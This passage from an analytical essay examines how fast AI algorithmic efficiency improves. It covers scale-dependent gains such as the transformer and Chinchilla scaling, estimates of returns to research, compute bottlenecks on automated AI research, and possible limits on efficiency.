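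None of these experiments includes post-training. They measure how efficiently a model learns from text, which leaves out the reinforcement learning used to build reasoning models. Patel and Han credit that reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the past two years. Ho's essay for Epoch AI calls for similar experiments at larger scale that include better data and post-training. Until someone runs them, the 18-month halving time applies only to pre-training small models on public data, as measured by easy benchmarks.

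## When an improvement saves more at larger scale

The exponential model also assumes that savings do not depend on scale. Under this assumption, a better method shifts the curve of capability against compute to the left without changing its slope. If the method also makes the curve steeper, its compute-equivalent gain grows as developers train larger models, and the improvement is scale-dependent.

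*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates scale-dependent improvements from those that help about equally at every scale. Sparse attention is one of its scale-dependent examples. In an ordinary transformer, each token attends to all the earlier tokens, so the compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length. With sparse attention, each token attends to only a selection of them, and the compute for n tokens grows as n√n. Sparse attention therefore cuts attention compute by a factor proportional to √n, which is ten times as large for 100,000 tokens as for 1,000.

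### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor E is a·C^(−α) with an old method and b·C^(−β) with a new one, where β is larger than α. If the old method uses C FLOP, the new method reaches the same loss with C′ FLOP, where

b · C′^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

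The gain is constant if α and β are equal, because C drops out, and rises as a power of C if β is larger than α. In that case, if C grows by a constant factor each year, f does too, so the gain grows exponentially even without further inventions.

In this formula, C is the old method's compute budget. After developers switch to the new method, they use C′ instead, and the gain in terms of C′ is (a/b)^(1/α) · C′^(β/α−1).

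In this example with invented numbers, α is 0.06, β is 0.09, and the two methods are equally good at the starting budget. The gain is then the square root of the factor by which C′ has grown. The table shows what happens if developers use four times as much compute each year, with the starting budget set to 1.

| Year | Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Gain |
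|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 1 billion | 1,024 |

The compute needed for any fixed capability fell only once, when the new method appeared. A capability that took 64 units with the old method takes 16 with the new one, in both year two and year ten. A forecaster who compared each year's model with the old method would still report that efficiency doubles every year, because each comparison is at a higher capability than the one before, where the new method saves more.

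This leads to double-counting. The forecaster multiplies fourfold growth in compute by twofold growth in efficiency and gets eightfold growth in effective compute, which is correct while compute keeps quadrupling. If compute stopped growing, the same forecaster would still expect effective compute to double every year, but it would not grow at all. If compute only doubled each year, effective compute would grow 2.8-fold, not the forecast fourfold. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute, so a forecast can't treat the two rates as independent.

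*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress of this kind has the same effect as faster growth in the leading developers' investment. In the example, it turns fourfold annual growth into eightfold, but a developer whose budget stays at 1 gains nothing.

### Transformers and LSTMs at increasing sizes

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on one small model, which can't show how a gain changes with scale. They therefore trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, an older-style transformer without four of the newer components, and an LSTM. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind. They set E to 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶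 FLOP upwards.

| Model | Loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 · C^(−0.093) |
| Older transformer | 74.9 · C^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 39.7 · C^(−0.067) |

As compute grows, the transformers' loss falls faster than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, the level used in the ablations, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The figure of 29 already seems to involve some extrapolation. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach 4.4, but the largest LSTM, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, would have used only about 10¹⁷.

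The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, and changing the optimiser made little difference to it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these improvements as independent of scale. That is a reasonable approximation, but the effect of a small difference in exponents grows with compute. Taken literally, the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 means that the newer components reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 2 at 10²² FLOP.

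For the compute typical of 2017, the researchers estimated that moving from the LSTM to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 77. Sanderson and colleagues had estimated a factor of 20 to 50 from the translation results in the original transformer paper. The lower figure comes from the smaller transformer, which did as well as a system that used 23 times as much compute. The upper figure comes from a larger transformer that roughly matched a system that used 52 times as much, but that system combined several models, which takes a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy.

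Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models at two sizes. The changes they had classed as scale-dependent made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones about as good as the baseline. This trend is consistent with a scale-dependent improvement, but the changes didn't save compute at either size.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Correcting the rule for dividing compute between model size and data also saved more at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute means a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each in this case, and trained Chinchilla accordingly. Later research traced the earlier error to the small size of Kaplan's models,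 to parameters left out of the count, and to a fixed-length warm-up at the start of training.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction instead of training models. They assumed that the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues is true, worked out the loss that each budget gives under Kaplan's rule, and then found how much compute the better rule would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these gains:

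| Compute used under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two rules give almost the same result around 10¹⁹ FLOP but diverge at larger scales, because Kaplan's rule leaves models increasingly short of data as they grow. In their study of language models, Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation and found a 2- to 4-fold gain at the scale of the largest models of the time.

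Only developers who had followed Kaplan's rule could gain this much, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developer used. Kaplan's rule was only two years old when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it, so some of the gain may have come from undoing a recent mistake, and that kind of gain can't be extrapolated.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

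Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the typical compute budget of notable models in 2023. The table shows the gain from each change relative to an LSTM, with shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
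| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the gain, and both save more at larger scale. These figures come from the latest version of the paper. Earlier versions gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, a figure other writers still quote. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain hardware would give in a decade if its efficiency doubled every two years.

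The eight-month estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, 6.5 times the reconstructed 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. However, the 22,000-fold gain is counted from 2014, although they describe both totals as covering 2012 to 2023.

The size of the gap depends on how one corrects this. All the changes in the reconstruction date from 2017 or later, so its total is still 3,360 if the count starts in 2014. The gap then stays at 6.5, but the reconstruction's average rate rises from the paper's 2.1-fold a year to about 2.5-fold (a halving time of nine months). If both counts start in 2012 instead, the eight-month study's rate applies for two more years, which raises that study's total to about 200,000, or 60 times the reconstruction's.

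### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times that. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes going from these experiments to that budget as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", and notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

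The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The combined gain of about 1,300 from the two scale-dependent changes means that an LSTM would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match an older-style transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the LSTM's curve has to hold for eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment. If the LSTM is instead the model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the same fitted curves give a gain of about 230. "The gain at 2023 compute" could therefore refer to either figure.

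The total is also very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 per cent, or only about 0.006. With the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more secure than the total of 3,360.

The LSTM's slope is probably the least reliable number in the study. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done very little research on scaling LSTMs, so better settings at large sizes could give a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues made some effort to be fair to the LSTM. They found that one layer worked better than two, and they removed dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it made the results worse. But they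 followed 2017 practice and traced errors back over only 32 tokens when training the LSTM, while the transformer could use 128, which may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage.

The transformer's exponent is better established, because an independent study with the same tokens and similar data found values from 0.092 to 0.106. But Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154 with different text and tokens, so exponents from one experiment may not apply to other models.

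The total leaves out better data, although it was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment. The effect of better data could also grow or shrink with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites research which found that filtering the training text helps at small scale but does harm when there is enough compute.

Post-training is missing too. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the gain from the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models probably depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward it. Nobody has measured how this gain changes with compute.

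Ho objects more directly to treating scale as the main explanation. If measured progress came mostly from applying a few old inventions at larger scale, it should slow down when training compute grows slowly. In February 2026, he noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data explained this more easily. His observation doesn't refute the experiments, which stop at methods from 2023 and cover only pre-training, but it means their conclusion may not apply to recent progress.

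Larger observational datasets haven't settled the question either. Ho and colleagues assumed for their benchmark index that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale. They acknowledged that compute requirements might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but didn't have enough data to test this.

### One series of models, two rates

If savings depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, in line with the historical trend. Compared with LSTMs, these models become about 63 per cent more efficient each year, so the compute needed halves every 17 months. Compared with dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, they are always twice as efficient, so the annual growth in efficiency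 is 0 per cent.

Both rates correctly describe the same models. The 63 per cent rate comes from the difference in slope between transformers and LSTMs, combined with growing compute budgets, while the 0 per cent rate comes from assuming that a mixture of experts reduces compute by the same factor at every scale.

That assumption may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from a mixture of experts grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if it does grow, the series also improves relative to dense transformers, and the 0 per cent is too low. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360 to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share from 88 to 97 per cent.

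Algorithmic progress therefore has a single rate only if savings are the same at every scale. A claim such as "efficiency doubles every year" is definite only if it specifies a reference method and a level of compute or capability. Today's best method is the sensible reference for a forecast, because developers have already switched away from LSTMs. Progress measured against an LSTM could stay fast for years even if nobody found a better method than the current one.

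The measured gain is also much smaller when compute is held fixed. In Forethought's comparison, which uses an earlier version of the reconstruction, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold along the historical growth in compute (a halving time of about 7 months) and 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP (about 13 months). Even the gain at constant compute comes mostly from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. In the latest version, the other changes would save less than a factor of 3 at that scale between 2017 and 2023, a halving time of about four years. Patel and Han measured a similar halving time, 3.2 years, for model recipes. Both figures leave out the effect of better data.

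### Algorithms that wait for compute

In the usual economic model, capability depends only on effective compute, A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to make use of them. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Researchers normally infer the quality of algorithms from measured efficiency, which is capability divided by compute.

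| A | T | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the alternative | Measured efficiency in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 200 |

In the alternative model, doubling A from 100 to 200 has no effect while T is still 100. When T then doubles, capability quadruples and measured efficiency doubles, although nobody has improved the algorithms further. If many good algorithms already existed but needed more compute to take effect, measured efficiency would grow at the same rate as compute.

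Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. The evidence is too weak for that claim, since it comes from small models and a long extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues also still use the usual model in their own calibration, to infer the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. They warn that this inference fails if progress depends on scale, because a scaling law measures only the effect of compute.

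They also give a reason why past data might understate progress at fixed compute. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, in which case the slow rate at 10¹⁸ FLOP partly reflects that focus. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

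Forethought counters that a scale-dependent improvement is easier to notice in a large experiment, where even a poor early version may clearly beat a well-tuned older method. In a small experiment, the same idea may look useless. A limit on compute could therefore prevent researchers from discovering such methods as well as from benefiting from them. Nobody has evidence on which of these two effects would be stronger.

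The question matters for proposals to limit training runs. One would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP, and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the limit could do after five years what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. That is a strong argument for restricting research on algorithms as well. If the requirement halved only every 13 months, the same run could do what takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Forethought concludes that a limit on compute would probably work better than its supporters think, and that there is less need to restrict research. But the 13-month estimate is for 10¹⁸ FLOP, not 10²⁴, and developers could still benefit from new methods that work below the limit.

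Forethought draws the opposite conclusion about plans that would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would increase the largest training runs a million-fold by 2035, from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP. If gains continued to depend on compute as the published fits for transformers and LSTMs suggest, an improvement with the same advantage in slope would become roughly 100 to 200 times more valuable over that period, even without further discoveries.

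## Research effort, limits and the shape of the curve

For the halving time to stay fixed, improvements must keep arriving at a steady proportional pace. That depends on how much research people do and on how hard the next improvement is to find. Growth economists combine the two in one equation, which several AI forecasters have adopted:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is efficiency, R is research effort (people, chips for experiments, or both) and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed only 1.4-fold, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

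growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

With constant research effort, efficiency grows exponentially forever if β is zero, but if β is 0.5, its growth rate halves every time efficiency quadruples.

### Four curves from one equation

If effort is constant and β equals 1, A drops out of the right-hand side of the first equation. Efficiency then rises by the same amount every year, so its graph over time is a straight line.

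If research effort R grows exponentially, efficiency A eventually does too. Its growth rate can hold steady only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so efficiency must grow at λ/β times the rate of effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r. Each doubling of cumulative effort then multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When effort triples every year, efficiency also triples if r is 1, but grows only 1.7-fold if r is 0.5.

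The other two curves arise if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and better algorithms let those chips run proportionally more of them. R is then proportional to A, so

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β)

Efficiency grows exponentially only if r is exactly 1. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency and the curve is hyperbolic. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

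The table uses invented values, chosen so that efficiency doubles in the first two years in every row.

| Research effort | λ | β | r | Efficiency in year 4 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Years to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | about 2,000 |
| Doubles every two years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | 20 |
| Proportional to efficiency | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 59 | 65,000 | 15 |
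| Proportional to efficiency | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 21 | 224 | 28 |

In the third row, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before, and efficiency would become infinite in year 30. But after four years the last three rows differ by only about 10 per cent, so a short record can't show which one a field is following.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether constant research effort is enough for exponential growth. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then divided the technology's growth rate by that number to get research productivity, which would stay constant if β were zero.

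"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity fell in almost every area it examined. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Across the American economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years.

Assuming that λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues also estimated β. The last column converts their figures to r, which is then 1/β.

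| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields (two measures) | −6.2% and −9.9% | 4.5 and 7.2 | 0.22 and 0.14 |
| Whole economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Chips have by far the highest returns in this table, although research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole. It fell because the industry kept adding researchers and so moved quickly into harder problems. A β of 0.2 implies that the growth rate would have taken about 14 years to halve if the number of researchers had stopped growing. An exponential trend that depends on growing effort can therefore slow gradually after the effort levels off.

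Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Chips had become millions of times denser, so doubling the density again unsurprisingly took more people. Measured by the absolute increase in density per researcher, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is still the right question for a halving time, because a halving time measures proportional change.

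*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that patents per unit of research spending have been rising in American firms, but that firms have been growing less for a given growth in their patents. The growth rate per researcher can therefore fall even if researchers aren't running out of ideas. But patent counts don't measure how much each idea improves efficiency, so this finding does little to change the estimates of β.

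### Is productivity growth a straight line?

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether total factor productivity grows exponentially, as economists normally assume. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for. Philippon fitted an exponential and a straight line to American data from 1947 to 1983, and both fitted about equally well. When he extended them to 2019, the exponential ended up far too high, while the straight line stayed close to the data. With productivity set to 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.0245 every year.

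Across 23 countries, the exponential's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 per cent larger than the straight line's. But over longer periods Philippon needs several straight lines, because the yearly additions changed in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930. He links most of these breaks to technologies with very many uses, such as electricity.

Jason Crawford, replying in *Is growth linear, not exponential?* on his blog The Roots of Progress, accepts the result for recent decades. But he points out that growth over many centuries has been faster than linear, and probably faster than exponential, so the breaks in a linear trend would have to become larger and more frequent. Philippon briefly suggests that the breaks occur at random, with a probability of 0.5 to 1 per cent a year, which would not produce that pattern. Crawford's point is a good objection to the straight line as a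 description of long-run growth, though not to its record over a few decades.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared how well a straight line and an exponential had predicted American productivity ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, but by 2022 it overwhelmingly favoured the straight line. However, they couldn't reject a curve that bends upwards less than an exponential does.

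They conclude that β is close to 1 for the whole economy. A β of 1 gives a straight line only if research effort is constant, and Bloom and colleagues found that effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If λ is 1, equal yearly additions despite that rise would imply a β well above 1. Jones and colleagues point out that recorded research spending misses much innovation, so the true growth in effort is uncertain.

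This shows that people can mistake a straight line for an exponential for decades when growth is slow, but not that AI efficiency grows linearly. Jones and colleagues calculate that it takes about ten years to tell the two apart when growth is 2 per cent a year and noise is 1 per cent. Measurements of AI efficiency are much noisier, but the growth is also much faster. If efficiency doubles every year, an exponential and a straight line with the same initial slope differ by a factor of four after about four years. If it doubles every two years, that takes about eight years. The image-classification record covers seven years, and a straight line already did badly there.

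### Returns to research in AI

If both efficiency and effort have been growing steadily, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. They estimate that effort also grows about threefold a year, because staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. That gives an r of about 1, which is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

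The value of r depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If research effort triples every year, r is 2.1 with Ho's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, and 0.41 with the 1.57-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiment on small models. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and notes that some of them assume a threefold gain, which he considers too low.

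But a higher measured rate doesn't necessarily mean higher returns to research. If savings depend on scale, an r calculated from the whole gain is too high for predicting what researchers could do with a fixed number of chips.

### What slower compute growth would do

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that algorithmic progress would slow if compute grew more slowly, whereas forecasters often assume it would continue at the same pace. In their model, R is the compute that researchers use for experiments, so efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute and adjusts to a change in that rate within months.

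Suppose that r is 1 and that compute for both training and experiments grows fourfold a year. Efficiency also grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 16-fold. If compute growth falls to twofold, efficiency growth also falls to twofold, which lengthens the halving time from six months to a year, and effective compute grows only fourfold. A forecaster who assumed that efficiency would still grow fourfold would expect effective compute to grow eightfold.

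The same reasoning applies to METR's time horizon. If the horizon is proportional to a fixed power γ of effective compute, then

growth rate of horizon = γ · (1 + r) · growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the horizon's growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

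Under OpenAI's own projections of compute, in which growth slows from about 2028, a horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

Those dates are based on a horizon that doubles every seven months. METR has since measured much faster growth, so they now look too late. The acceleration is also a problem for the theory. If horizon growth is strictly proportional to compute growth, nearly halving the doubling time would require research compute to grow almost twice as fast as before. Either its growth did speed up that much, or something else also drives progress.

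Research effort may well depend on human or automated labour too, and an extended version of the model combines labour with compute. Suppose both have been growing fourfold a year and count equally. If compute growth slows to twofold a year while labour growth stays the same, efficiency growth slows from fourfold to 2.8-fold a year, with r still at 1. The halving time then lengthens only from six months to eight.

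Growth in compute could plausibly slow because larger clusters of chips take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year of lead time. Companies could keep increasing the size of their training runs for another year or two by moving compute away from other uses, but that would leave less for experiments.

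### The case for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research. Companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would speed up at once. Whether it would then keep accelerating on the same chips depends on r.

Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and four months for running models. It concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so r is probably above 1. Doubling every six months is a fourfold gain a year, so if the number of researchers grows two- to threefold a year, r is between 1.3 and 2. But this calculation attributes all the progress to researchers, when it also required more chips.

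Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that research effort is proportional to efficiency. They find that, with r at 1, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the productivity benefit was still unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

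This conclusion depends on the same uncertain r. If r is 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's figure would be enough. If the true productivity gain is only twofold, the increase is 4.4 per cent per point, which is too low for either value of r. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The newest models could also have a stronger effect than an average since early 2025 shows.

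### How much research does AI do now?

Other evidence from 2026 shows that AI use in research is rising quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

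Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports an outside measurement based on the public code of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. In a year, the share of contributors' working days on which they merged code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Most of these figures measure activity rather than progress. Engineers can write eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and a 100-fold increase may have started from almost nothing. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but choosing well between options is only one part of research. METR found that Anthropic's progress on the capability index roughly doubled in speed, which is stronger evidence, but the finding doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI.

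### Bottlenecks

Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains the economists' version of this objection, which Epoch AI has also made. Let L be research labour and K compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. If they count equally, a standard formula for the pace of research is

pace = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

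A negative ρ means one input can't fully replace the other. With ρ at −0.2 and K fixed, ten times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times makes it 24 times as fast. Even unlimited labour couldn't raise the pace above about 30 times today's.

At thirty times today's pace, a halving time of eight months would shrink to about eight days. That pace couldn't last on a fixed stock of chips. Once compute limits progress, adding researchers has almost no effect, so research effort is effectively constant again, and growth slows if β is above zero.

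Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This reply is weaker if small experiments aren't informative enough and researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research was inconclusive, so nobody knows whether −0.2 is realistic.

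Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can do different things at the same time and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. Many AI experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million automated researchers would need a way to avoid repeating each other's work.

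Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, treats useful effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for coordinating them. If coordination improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual conclusion about acceleration still holds. If it improves more slowly, the acceleration may be weaker. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

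He still thinks automation will probably lead to explosive growth and notes that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone measures this, an r above 1 is not enough to predict an explosion.

Partial automation can also produce a short burst of progress. Suppose that two parts of training each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They expect the tasks that improve slowly, or "weak links", to restrain growth.

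### How low can the requirement go?

Training always takes some computation, however fast research moves. The minimum is higher if a capability depends on facts that a model can't work out for itself, because training then has to process the data that contains them. For a trillion bits of such facts, handling each bit once would take very roughly 10¹² operations, which is 14 orders of magnitude less than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

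A floor that low would not affect any practical forecast, but the true floor could be much higher. The compute used by existing models is only an upper bound on it. Finding the floor itself would require a proof that no method, including those nobody has thought of, could use less compute. Such proofs are difficult even for simple mathematical problems, and the capability of a language model is much less precisely defined than those are.

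The history of other algorithms is also inconclusive. Forethought cites a study of many kinds of algorithm over several decades. For large problems, close to half had hardly improved, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. An algorithm that has stopped improving may already be as efficient as possible, or researchers may not have found a better one.

Forecasters therefore have to guess these limits. Cotra chose hers by judgement, and Epoch AI polled its own staff for its Direct Approach model, which forecasts when developers could afford to train transformative AI. The model draws a different limit for each simulation. The median limit is a total gain of about 5.2 orders of magnitude from the early 2020s, and the middle 80 per cent run from 2.2 to 12.

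If v is the efficiency that the exponential trend predicts and l is the limit, the model uses

efficiency = l · (1 − e^(−v/l))

When the trend reaches a tenth of the limit, efficiency is 5 per cent below the trend. By the time the trend reaches the limit itself, efficiency is at 63 per cent of the limit, and growth soon almost stops. Other curves would slow down earlier, and there is no evidence about which curve is right.

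A faster rate reaches a fixed limit sooner. The table shows how long a pure exponential would take.

| Limit on the total gain | Halving every two years | Halving every eight months | Tenfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 orders of magnitude | 15 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 20 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 5.2 | 35 years | 12 years | 5.2 years |
| 12 | 80 years | 27 years | 12 years |

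If the compute needed for a fixed capability can fall by at most 3 orders of magnitude, that limit hardly matters to a ten-year forecast when the compute halves every two years, but a tenfold fall every year would reach the limit after three years and the exponential decline would end.

Fast progress in the past is also evidence against low limits. If efficiency grew 22,000-fold in the decade or so up to 2023, anyone who predicted at the start of that period that it could grow at most 1,000-fold was wrong. But past gains can't show how much further efficiency can grow.

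The compute needed can fall tenfold a year for ten years only if a total reduction of at least 10 orders of magnitude is possible. The Direct Approach distribution puts the probability of that at about 16 per cent, counting from the model's starting date. Halving every two years for ten years requires a reduction of only 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the same distribution puts the probability that this is possible at about 97 per cent.
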